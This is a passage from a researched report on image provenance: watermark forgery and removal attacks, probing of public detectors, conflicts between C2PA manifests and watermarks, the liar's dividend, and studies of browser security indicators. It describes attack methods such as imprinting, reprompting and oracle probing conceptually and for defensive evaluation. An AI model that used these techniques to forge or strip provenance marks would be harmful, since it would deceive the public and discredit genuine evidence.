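| 1,000 marked and unmarked images, to train a network | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% |
| Use of the watermarking service | 100% | 80% | 54% | 83% |

MBRS had a 256-bit payload in this test, so 83% is about 212 bits, well above the 192 in the earlier example. That is an average, so it does not show how many individual forgeries a detector would accept. The forgeries also altered the pictures more than a good watermark should, and the method can blur fine natural textures such as water. Someone who could get the watermarking service to mark a picture of their choice did about as well on three of the schemes, with much less visible change. A company that marks its customers' own uploads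 lets forgers do this.

TrustMark resisted every attack. Souček and colleagues think this may be because both its encoder and its decoder depend heavily on the picture, so a mark taken from one picture is hard to read in another. Video Seal's encoder also adapts the mark to the picture, but its decoder largely ignores the picture and so accepts a copied mark. Souček and colleagues recommend training decoders to reject marks that come from a different image. TrustMark still raised many false alarms on unmarked pictures, so resistance to forgery does not guarantee a low rate of accidental matches.

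The four schemes did not include SynthID. Gowal and colleagues write that they trained SynthID to tie each mark to its image, so that a mark copied from one image would be less likely to work on another. This is the right aim, but the Video Seal result suggests that its success depends on how strictly the decoder enforces that tie.

### The Bochum attacks on semantic watermarks

Some watermarks are added while the AI model is generating the picture. Many image generators start with random noise and refine it in steps into a picture. Semantic watermarks, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, hide a pattern in the starting noise, which influences the whole composition. To check a picture, the detector approximately reverses this process and looks for the pattern in the noise it recovers. These watermarks survive many edits that destroy a pattern in the pixels, and researchers had considered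 them especially robust.

Andreas Müller and four colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum presented two attacks that forge AI image watermarks at a leading computer vision conference in June 2025. Both need just one picture with the target watermark, according to the university's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition*. *SemBind* (2026) says that attacks of this type usually assume the forger can request pictures from the company's generator and knows how the watermark works in general, but has neither the secret key nor the company's model. The forger instead runs a substitute model, which is similar enough to the company's to recover a rough version of the watermarked noise used to generate the picture.

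In the imprinting attack, the forger slightly alters a real photograph until its recovered noise resembles that of the marked picture. The Bochum team demonstrated this on a photograph of a dog and a cat, producing a forgery with slightly shifted edges and a little blurring. An official could use this reversal attack to dismiss a genuine photograph such as the Courier's.

The reprompting attack starts from the recovered noise and generates a new picture from a different text prompt. The picture carries the company's watermark even though the company's system never made it. A forger could use this to blame the company for an image that its safety rules would have blocked, or to blame a particular customer if the watermark's payload identifies one.

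Both attacks worked across several kinds of image generator. Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, count Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading among the watermarks still vulnerable to forgery. They are promoting a rival watermark, but *SemBind* also describes the Bochum attacks as substantially more powerful than the earlier averaging method.

The Bochum researchers knew of no effective defence in 2025. *SemBind* has since proposed one, which ties the watermark to the meaning of the picture so that a new subject no longer fits the old mark. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a forger who works without the company's model must introduce a minimum amount of distortion, even with better technique, which a defender can look for. How much protection this gives in practice will depend on how closely the forger's model resembles the company's, and capable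 open models are easy to obtain.

None of these experiments directly tests SynthID, which Google adds after generation. They do show that surviving edits is poor evidence that a watermark resists forgery. Robustness even helps the imprinting attack, because a detector that tolerates a lot of damage to genuine marks will also tolerate an inexact copy.

Text watermarks have a similar but earlier history. They nudge a language model's choice of words according to a secret rule. By 2024, researchers had shown that an outsider with enough of the model's output could work out the rule well enough to write text that carried the mark. Today, the fragility of text watermarks is a more basic problem. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats all of them and that they work less well on short passages. Omidi, Dong and Wang report in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation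 Attack* that they completely broke detection in Google's text version of SynthID, although their attack does not forge the mark.

### Probing a public detector

The public cannot check a watermark without some access to a detector, but a forger can learn from every result the detector returns. In what security researchers call an oracle attack, the forger submits altered versions of a picture and uses the results to find which changes bring it closer to acceptance. The forger learns much more from a numerical score than from a yes or no, and the most from a published neural network, which lets them calculate the best changes directly. The same method works in reverse to remove a watermark.

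Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. They aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale, and one protection they list is limiting the number of queries. Young and colleagues want companies to add stronger safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public.

Google at first offered no public programming interface for SynthID detection, partly to avoid giving attackers a guide to bypassing it, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. People could check single files with Gemini, Google's chatbot, while journalists had to join a waiting list for a dedicated website. On 7 October 2026 Google released its image and video detector worldwide, according to Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. Readers can now check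 a suspicious picture much more easily, but Google has to rely more on the watermark's design and on its own ability to recognise unusual patterns of use to resist probing.

If probing exposes a weakness, Google can update the detector quickly, but the encoder is harder to fix. Gowal and colleagues point out that a detector has to keep recognising marks already in circulation, so forgers may still be able to exploit a flaw in an old encoder after a new version replaces it. By October 2025 SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

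### Watermarks that anyone can check

A watermark based on a digital signature could, in principle, remove the need to share a secret. The company would sign the payload, and anyone could check it with the public key.

However, signatures are long, and the detector must recover every bit correctly. A common type takes up 512 bits, whereas the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries 136. One experimental watermark, ChunkySeal, carries 1,024 bits, which is enough to hold such a signature. But if each bit independently had a 99% chance of surviving, all 512 would survive only about 0.6% of the time. Error-correcting codes can repair the damage, but they add more bits, which makes the watermark more visible or easier to destroy.

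The signature must also be tied to the particular image, or a forger can copy it to another one. If the mark is supposed to survive compression, the signature has to cover something more stable than the exact pixels, such as a soft hash. Researchers have already built different images with matching soft hashes, as Kazempourradi and colleagues note in their review of earlier attacks.

In Ko and Kim's PP-Mark, the generator derives a watermark from its secret key, the prompt, the model and other settings, and hides it in the picture's starting noise. It then issues a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the generator knew the key and followed the rules for making the watermark, without revealing the key. The receipt also includes a hash of the finished picture's pixels, so a forger cannot attach the receipt to another picture.

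To keep the proof short, the system checks 32 of 1,000 recorded positions in the watermark, and the picture's hash determines which ones. A record with half of its positions faked would escape detection at most about once in four billion attempts. With only a tenth faked, it could escape about 3% of the time. To forge a receipt for a known company's claim, an outsider would also need the company's secret key.

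PP-Mark has two levels of checking, with very different guarantees:

- The quick check looks only for the watermark and takes 0.72 seconds. It tolerates common compression, but it relies on the generator having made the mark honestly.
- The full check also requires a valid receipt for the exact pixels. Ko and Kim project that issuing a receipt takes 17 seconds, though the generator has to do this only once per picture.

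A platform that recompresses a picture therefore breaks the full check, unless the company issues a new receipt. The receipt also has to travel with the picture or be stored in a database, so people can lose it or strip it much as they do a manifest. Only the weaker check survives a screenshot. PP-Mark's security proof also assumes that the checker already knows which claim belongs to the genuine company. An impostor could run the same system with their own key and issue valid receipts under a name like the company's. Readers would need something like C2PA's trust list to tell the impostor from the company.

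### The dispute over SynthID

SynthID is the watermark most worth testing against forgery, because other companies now rely on it. OpenAI began adding it to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata. In October, Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* that Apple was adding it to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some photographs edited with AI. A SynthID check becomes more useful as more companies add the watermark, but Gowal and colleagues warn that supplying a watermark to other companies also creates more ways to attack it, since those companies can hold both marked and unmarked copies of the same picture.

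In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and shown how to strip the watermark from AI images or insert it into other pictures. Weatherbed reported in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that Google called the claim untrue, but the company's quoted denial addressed removal but not insertion. Weatherbed did not test the tool, and no independent test of the insertion claim seems to have appeared since.

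The claim is plausible, given how well similar attacks work on other watermarks, but it remains unproven. Testing it would not be difficult now that the detector is public. Researchers could apply the developer's method to a large set of photographs with documented origins and count how many the detector accepts, using unaltered copies for comparison.

Evidence on removing watermarks is somewhat better. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that several advanced attacks defeated SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator. The sample is small, and the researchers had to use Gemini to check the results because they had no direct access to SynthID's detector.

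Gemini has not always reported the results of AI-image checks reliably. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) used it to check a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools but, in a third test, reported that Google's AI had not made the image. In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a more consistent fault. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) describes uploading real and AI-generated files in different orders in four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when Schenk asked about the second. Several colleagues reproduced the error with other files, and Google announced a fix on 16 July. Until then, anybody could make a real photograph appear AI-generated in a Gemini chat by uploading an AI image first, without altering any watermark.

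### SynthID's record in use

Ordinary editing seems to affect SynthID much less. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says the mark usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression but may disappear after many changes. A French report, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, also describes it as particularly resistant to modification and compression, but cautions that it cannot solve disinformation.

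SynthID's best-known success came in July 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and rarely appeared in public afterwards. A picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show him in distress in a hospital bed. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture and identified it as AI-generated. According to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived repeated screenshots, which would have removed a manifest. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) called the case an unusual real-world demonstration of the technology.

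The case is good evidence that the watermark survives ordinary sharing and can expose a hoaxer who leaves it in place. It is weaker evidence about forgery, because a detector would give the same result for a genuine hospital photograph if someone had added a SynthID mark to it, and a politician's staff might have reason to want that result. Fact-checkers can reasonably treat the mark as strong evidence of AI involvement as long as no one has demonstrated a working forgery, but they would be wise to look for the original file and other photographs of the same scene when someone powerful would like to discredit the picture. Even a genuine mark can mislead if AI changed only a small detail of a real photograph.

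*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) independently tested OpenAI's checking tool on 200 real images and 200 from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The tool reported SynthID in none of the real images, which gives some reassurance about accidental errors, though the result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. It found the mark in only 36 of the AI images (18%), mainly because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark and had not applied it to most of them. Images from companies outside the scheme, and from many open models that people run on their own computers, carry no SynthID mark.

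## Scenario tests of conflicting and misleading results

A checking tool can mislead people even when nobody has forged a signature or watermark. A picture may carry two genuine signals that disagree, or the tool may summarise a genuine signal so briefly that the reader draws the wrong conclusion. Young and colleagues worked through such cases on paper. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Alexander Nemecek and three colleagues made pictures with contradictory signals and tried one on a public checking website.

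### Sixty combinations of results

Young and colleagues started from nearly ideal conditions. An AI company generates a picture in a secure data centre, signs it, adds an invisible watermark and records a fingerprint. Both the watermark and the fingerprint lead to a stored copy of the manifest. Once the picture is released, people may share, edit or attack it, and a validator tries the three methods in turn.

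The attached manifest may fit the file, fail to fit it, or be missing. The watermark check has five possible results. It may lead to a stored manifest that fits the file, to one that doesn't fit, or to an empty place in the database; the check may fail because of an error; or the detector may find no watermark at all. The fingerprint check has the same five. That makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60 as possible. Their ratings fall into a simple pattern:

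| Confidence | Combinations | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | The attached manifest is valid and fits the file |
| High | 4 | The attached manifest is missing or doesn't fit, but the watermark leads to a stored one that does |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't fit the file |
| Lowest | 18 | The watermark leads to no manifest, but the fingerprint matches |
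| None | 12 | The watermark leads to no manifest, and the fingerprint gives no match |

The 20 high-confidence combinations therefore fall into two groups. In 16 of them, the attached manifest alone determines the rating, so the validator doesn't need to check the watermark or fingerprint. A picture with a valid manifest, no detectable watermark and no fingerprint match gets the same rating as one on which all three agree. In the other four, the watermark recovers the right manifest after someone has removed the attached one or replaced it with one that doesn't match.

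"High confidence" here means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues do not vouch for the truth of those statements unless the same company generated and signed the picture online.

Each of the 60 combinations is a set of results from the same three methods, although The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes them as combinations of methods. Some are far more common than others, so the figure of 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result at all until more companies adopt C2PA.

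### Three worked attacks

The first worked attack makes a real photograph look synthetic. Suppose an official who wants to discredit the Courier's photograph of the collapsed bridge uses an AI editor to erase a traffic cone from it. The editor signs an accurate record that AI changed part of the picture. A tool that reads only the watermark then labels the photograph AI-generated or AI-modified. Stricter signature checks would not help, because every statement in the file is true. Young and colleagues want tools to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed, so that readers can see that the edit removed the cone and did not alter the bridge. They also want platforms to keep the full manifest and let people download it. Even then, the official could post a screenshot of only the short label.

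The second scenario is the attack described earlier, in which someone strips the marks from an AI image and signs a screen capture of it as a camera photograph. If the validator has information that the certificate was stolen, it displays no provenance or a low-security result. Otherwise, even a validator that follows all of Microsoft's advice can present the image as a camera photograph. The remedy lies mostly outside the validator, because C2PA has to keep its information about trusted signers up to date and certificates have to state accurately how secure each device is. Version 2.3 of the specification provides for security levels, but Young and colleagues found no guidance on how to display them. Quick updates are also hard to count on, as the slow response to Nikon's revoked certificates showed.

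In the third attack, a camera without C2PA records the date and time as ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. Someone changes the date to make an old disaster look current or a current one look old. A tool that accepts unsigned metadata displays the false date. One that ignores unsigned metadata avoids the error but gives the reader no date. Young and colleagues recommend that cameras sign this information and that platforms distinguish signed from unsigned data. Signing would make the attack harder, though researchers have replaced the time-stamp on a signed picture.

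All three attacks are hypothetical examples illustrated with mock-up displays. Nobody showed the displays to readers, and Young and colleagues left studies of user experience to later work. Their prediction that a thumbnail or a marked region would counter an attack is sensible, but it assumes that people open the panel and understand it.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and its procedure treats C2PA's manifests as decisive. Even so, Hany Farid, an outside expert and professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, thought industry-wide adoption would make it significantly harder to deceive the public, although skilled attackers and governments could still get around it. According to The Decoder, Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow its own recommendations.

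### A valid manifest beside an AI watermark

Microsoft's table leaves out 15 of the 75 combinations. In five of these, the attached manifest fits the file but the watermark leads to a manifest that doesn't. This could easily happen if someone saved a watermarked AI image in another format and signed it again with a false account of its origin. Young and colleagues call the table illustrative, but their procedure would miss the contradiction because the validator stops once it finds a valid manifest.

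Nemecek's team studied this contradiction. They sorted pictures by whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | "Silent zone" | "Fragile provenance" |
| **Valid manifest** | "Authenticated content" | "Verified synthetic" if the manifest discloses AI; "authenticated fake" if it doesn't |

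C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI generated a picture, so a forger can make an authenticated fake without breaking any cryptography. The team generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and added a 256-bit watermark with Meta's Pixel Seal. They signed one copy of each image with a manifest that named the generator and disclosed the use of AI. They signed another with a manifest that recorded an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and did not mention AI. Because the second manifest also names a different program and a different action, it is closer to a false statement than to the omission of one field, which is how the team describes the difference.

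They then submitted one image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website. The site reported that AI had generated the image when it carried the honest manifest, but presented it as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. The only warning was that the site did not recognise the issuer of the team's self-made certificate.

The team's remedy is an audit that reads both signals and compares them. They tested it on seven sets of 500 images:

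- unmarked images with no manifest
- watermarked images with no manifest
- watermarked images with the honest manifest
- watermarked images with the misleading manifest
- three further sets with the misleading manifest, which the team had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 authenticated fakes. It counted a watermark as present when at least about 75% of the bits matched, and even in the most damaged image, 90% matched.

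This perfect score mostly confirms that Pixel Seal survives mild editing. The audit applies a fixed rule to two results, so it is right whenever the signature check and the watermark detector are right. The 3,500 cases also come from only 500 pictures, all AI-generated. The team never tested the "authenticated content" state, which would include an honestly signed camera photograph, so they did not directly measure how often the audit would flag a genuine photograph as fake. That could matter a great deal with another watermark, such as TrustMark. Its built-in detectors raise many false alarms, so an audit that relied on them would presumably flag many genuine photographs.

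The home-made certificate is a smaller weakness. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were at best "valid" but not "trusted", and an attentive reader would have seen the warning. Nemecek's team expects that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning. They are very likely right, since Buchanan's forged Pixel photographs carried trusted signatures, but they did not obtain such a certificate or run the images through commercial editing software.

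A more serious limit is that nobody in the experiment tried to remove or forge the watermark. If a forger removes it, the audit finds a valid manifest and no AI mark, so it classifies the fake as authenticated content. The team concedes that losing the watermark is arguably more dangerous than having it conflict with the manifest, because nothing is left to contradict the manifest.

A forged watermark could make the audit wrongly implicate honest people. For example, an official could add a forged AI watermark to a copy of the Courier's real photograph and sign that copy with a manifest that doesn't mention AI. The audit would then report the copy as a fake. The threshold is within reach, as forgers of other watermarks have matched more than 75% of the bits in laboratory tests. Microsoft's procedure would ignore the forged watermark, but it would also accept the misleading manifests that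 Nemecek's team made. Software that has only these two signals cannot determine which of them is false. A safer tool would report that they disagree and let someone who has examined the picture decide whether to call it fake.

### The Khanna photograph

Something close to Microsoft's first attack has since happened by accident. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a US congressman from California, posted on X a photograph of a football game he was watching on television with his father. OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in it, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). The next day Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family pictures, and posted a version with those pictures blocked out instead. He added that an odd-looking vent in the room was "really like that". The tool found no watermark in the second version.

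The tool seems to have worked properly both times. It detected that OpenAI's software had processed the first version, but it could not show how much the software had changed it. A record of the edited areas would have shown this, if the software altered nothing else.

Khanna's explanation rests partly on his word, because the absence of a watermark does not prove that a camera took the second picture. But comparing the two versions makes his explanation convincing. He was lucky to have the original and a large audience. Someone who had deleted the original, or whose phone the police had taken, could not have replied in this way.

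### The liar's dividend

If the photograph had shown Khanna doing something disgraceful, he could have pointed to the same watermark and called the picture a fake. The advantage people gain by calling real evidence fake has been known since 2018 as the "liar's dividend". A reversal attack would give the liar a technical result to cite, though a denial without evidence can be enough.

The strongest experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation.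 In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed opponents. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Both claims raised support for the politician among people who read about the scandal. In the two experiments that compared text with video, the increase was 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the first of these, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32 and 34%. The claims mostly failed to raise support among people who watched the scandal on video. Only the version that blamed opponents did so, by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, after having no significant effect in February 2021.

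The video result is reassuring but old. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. By November 2022, only 8% had not. AI video has improved a lot since then, so people today are probably more likely to believe a politician who calls a recording fake.

The size of the dividend is also uncertain. Claims of misinformation worked better than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues say only that they were at least as effective as a plain denial. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simply denying the story. The claims did not consistently reduce people's belief in the scandal, and in another experiment fact-checking could eliminate the gain. None of the politicians had a watermark or a checking tool's result to cite, so the researchers did not measure what a reversal attack would add.

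### Denial of real footage from Iran

The stakes were much higher in Iran, where mass protests began in late December 2025 and the government killed thousands of people in the crackdown that followed. It cut off the internet on 8 January 2026 for nearly three weeks, and fakes quickly filled the gap in information. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that by 14 January the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated videos of the protests, from both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views between them.

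Some of the damage began when people tried to improve real pictures. The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) described genuine footage of a person sitting in a Tehran street in front of police on motorbikes. Someone ran a blurry screenshot through an AI editing tool, which merged two of the officers into one. The Israeli government's Persian-language account shared the altered picture, and people then dismissed the protest itself as an Israeli conspiracy. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that defends video evidence of human rights abuses, recounts this in On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. The case resembles Microsoft's first attack, except that the damage from the AI editing was visible without a detector.

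A complete fake can also discredit a real picture of the same subject. One AI-generated image showed hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue. Government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026). France 24's journalists confirmed that the scene in the photograph was real by comparing it with several authentic videos, some filmed in the same courtyard. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Verified footage shows graphic scenes as bodies processed in Tehran morgue* (2026) separately verified three more videos from the morgue.

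Alimardani also describes a counterfeit exposure, in which an account claiming to belong to an exiled opposition group posted a protest video and said that someone had dubbed pro-monarchy chants over the original sound. Alimardani found that the same account had been the first to post the supposedly manipulated version, and concluded that it had created both the manipulation and the accusation. Pro-government accounts then spread the story. Alimardani attributes the account to the government because of its past tactics, which is plausible but not proven. Counterfeiting a verifier this way takes little effort, since it needs only two versions of a video and a confident explanation.

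Later in 2026 the accusations came from the other side. US strikes hit a school in the city of Minab on 28 February, and Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue that such lies "only have to create an interval of doubt". Checking tools added to the confusion. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes and fuelled rumours about his whereabouts.

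Much of this account depends on Alimardani, whose organisation campaigns for better provenance tools, although France 24 independently reached a similar conclusion about the morgue. The cases show that people made the accusations and others repeated them, but not how many people changed their minds. None involved a forged watermark or a misused certificate.

Content Credentials would have been little help to many of the witnesses. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs from Shiraz that show only blood on the pavement, because raising the phone higher could have given the photographer away. Guards also searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had protest footage. Under Microsoft's advice, a public checking tool would show no result for a picture that came out of Iran without credentials. Young and colleagues recognise that people may come to distrust such pictures as credentials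 spread, and suggest that tools could then display a notice that the origin cannot be established. Anyone who already distrusted the picture could easily take that notice as confirmation.

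## Experiments on whether people notice browser security indicators

Researchers have tested browser security indicators on ordinary people since the early 2000s, so the padlock has been studied for much longer than the "Cr" icon. For most of its history, a padlock beside a web address meant that the browser had an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to the site at that address and that a certificate authority had confirmed who controlled the address. It never showed that the owner was honest, and a criminal could get one for a fraudulent site. Most of the experiments concern phishing, in which criminals lure people to a copy of a bank's or shop's website to steal their passwords.

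Security indicators may fail to protect people who don't notice that one is missing, misunderstand one that is present, or accept an attacker's copy. The best-known experiments, published in 2006 and 2007, support these explanations to different degrees.

### Missing indicators

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out five ordinary tasks, such as looking up a balance. Their flyers at Harvard offered $25 to "help make online banking better" and did not say that the study was about security. During the last three tasks, software on the laptop altered the bank's pages to suggest an attack, although the connection to the bank remained secure:

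1. In the third task, the software removed the padlock and the letters "https" from the browser.
2. In the fourth, it also removed the site-authentication image, a picture that customers choose in advance and that the bank tells them to look for before they type their password. A notice in its place said that the bank was upgrading the feature.
3. In the fifth, a full-page warning replaced the password page and recommended closing the website.

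Of the 67 participants, 28 used their own accounts. The rest played a doctor with a test account, and about half of them read that the doctor worried about password security. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway, out of those whose behaviour the researchers could confirm.

| Sign of an attack | Own account | Playing a role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 |
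| No site-authentication image | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 57 |

Nobody mentioned the missing padlock when asked about difficulties with the task. The result for the missing picture is more troubling, because the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. A short notice with a misspelled heading was enough to explain the picture's absence. The forger of the Eastmoor picture could just as easily add a line saying that Content Credentials are temporarily unavailable.

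The tasks always came in the same order, and people had already seen two signs of trouble by the fifth, so the study did not measure precisely how much better a warning works than a missing picture. People who used their own accounts behaved more securely overall than those who played a role, so experiments with invented accounts probably exaggerate carelessness. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, questioned the classroom setting and the choice of participants, nearly all of whom were students. In their own test, familiarity with the images, higher pay and hints about security did not change how well the images worked. That answers part of their objection, though people may still behave differently at home.

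People also overlook indicators that are present. In 2006 Min Wu, Robert Miller and Simson Garfinkel tested browser toolbars that notified users of security concerns about a site. They gave participants other work so that looking for fakes was not the main task. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) report in *Why Phishing Works* that attackers' pages still obtained information 34% of the time in that experiment.

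### Misunderstood indicators

Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 university staff and students to judge whether each of 19 websites was fake and explain their decisions aloud. Twelve of the sites were fake. On average, participants judged 11.6 sites correctly, slightly fewer than the 12 they would have got by calling every site a fake. Because participants were told to look for fakes, the study could not test whether people overlook security indicators in everyday use. It is better evidence that people misunderstand them.

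In many of the mistakes, participants judged a real site to be fake. 77% of them rejected a genuine page from the broker E*Trade, which had a plain design for mobile phones and was hosted at another company's address. Participants preferred sites with professional pictures, animations and working links, all of which are easy to copy. The five people who looked only at the contents of the page, and never at the browser's address bar, had the five lowest scores.

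Four of the 22 participants had no idea what the padlock meant when asked afterwards, and another five associated it with security but could not say what it protected. Only one person, a system administrator, could correctly explain what a certificate was for.

The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage at "bankofthevvest.com", with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank with expert security knowledge. The page carried the logo of VeriSign, a certificate authority. Six participants clicked the logo and reached a genuine VeriSign page, which confirmed the certificate of the real bank. They could have discovered the trick only by comparing the address on that page with the one in their browser. The forger had linked to VeriSign's checking page from the wrong site rather than counterfeiting it. A forger does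 much the same by copying a watermark identifier that leads to a real Courier manifest.

Institutions can encourage such mistakes. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were on its site. But an attacker who relays pages between the customer and the bank can display the correct picture. One participant in the experiment by Schechter and colleagues disregarded the full-page warning partly because the correct picture appeared after it.

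Later surveys seem at first to contradict each other. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) built a Chrome extension that asked people about an indicator just after they visited a site that displayed it. Almost all of the 733 people who answered about the green padlock connected it with security, and only about 3% wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy. But in *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz (2022) surveyed 1,880 people and found that 89% had misconceptions.

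Much of the difference comes from what each survey counted as understanding the padlock. Felt and colleagues counted a general answer such as "security" as at least partly right, whereas the 11% in the later survey includes only people who expected the padlock to show a secure connection and nothing more. The earlier sample was also 90% male and came largely through technology websites. Most people probably knew that the padlock had something to do with security but expected too much from it.

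Respondents knew much less about the sign for an unencrypted page, which was then a small white sheet of paper. Only 21% of the 596 people who answered about it wrote that the page was not secure, and 1.5% thought the sign meant the opposite. Plain words helped in a separate survey with mock-up browser screens, where 58% felt "not at all safe" when a black circle appeared with "Not secure", compared with 40% when it appeared with "http". Felt and colleagues asked people about pictures of a browser and did not measure what they would do.

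### Drawn copies

A website cannot normally alter the browser's frame, which contains the address bar and the padlock, but it can draw anything inside the page, including a fake browser window with its own address bar and padlock. Dhamija and colleagues showed participants a fake PayPal site with a simulated browser frame, and 81% accepted it. Some participants also trusted a padlock on the page more than one displayed by the browser. Each website chooses the small icon shown for it in the address bar, but one participant believed these icons were better evidence because they "cannot be copied".

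In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested both fake browser windows drawn inside web pages and a new indicator for extended validation certificates. A certificate authority issues one of these certificates only after checking who controls the site's address and confirming that a legally registered company owns the site. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 displayed the company's name and turned the address bar green for sites with these certificates.

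Twenty-seven people first visited the real sites of PayPal and the Bank of the West, then classified 12 pages as real or fraudulent. One group saw the green bar without any explanation, a second saw it and read the browser's help file, and a control group never saw it. People could move the drawn windows around the page, and clicking the padlock opened invented certificate details. A fake phishing filter also showed a message that the site was not suspicious.

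Participants accepted 63% of the drawn windows, and only three people rejected all three they saw. Two of those three caught them by trying features the researchers had not copied, such as the right-click menu. People accepted windows in the wrong colour as often as ones that matched the rest of the screen, and most had trouble seeing the difference even after the researchers pointed it out. Nobody in the group without an explanation reported using the green bar. But each group had only about nine people, so the study could have detected only a large benefit from the green bar.

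People who had read the help file accepted more real pages and more fake ones, and significantly more drawn windows than the control group. Several had learned that the browser warns about phishing and concluded that a page without a warning was safe. This was a failure of understanding, but it made drawn copies more effective. Guides to Content Credentials could have a similar effect, since a reader who learns that software catches forgeries may be less careful when it reports nothing.

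An endorsement drawn on a web page can mislead people without imitating the browser. *Deceit and Deception*, a large study of phishing, found that people rated pages with deceptive addresses as more authentic when the pages showed graphics from supposed third-party endorsers.

### Chrome's test of company names

The early experiments used small groups and browsers that are now long out of date. In January 2019 Google tested the company name on a much larger scale. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes how Chrome hid the name for a random 1% of users of its standard version and kept showing it to another 1%. Each group included millions of installations. Over two weeks the researchers compared what people in the two groups did on sites with extended validation certificates.

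| Behaviour on these sites | Name displayed | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details used, per 100 times offered | 55.52 | 55.91 |
| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits in which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The name attracted clicks, but people who clicked it rarely did anything in the panel that opened. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether these people were curious or had clicked a large target by accident. They also looked at the 20 most visited sites separately. One had fewer visits when Chrome hid the name, but that figure did not account for differences in how much people browsed.

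This is far better evidence than a laboratory test with 27 people, but it measures something slightly different. Chrome removed the name from genuine sites, so people who carried on made no mistake. The test resembles a phishing attack only if the fake site is otherwise perfect, including an address that looks right. A missing name might still prompt someone to examine a slightly odd address, but Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

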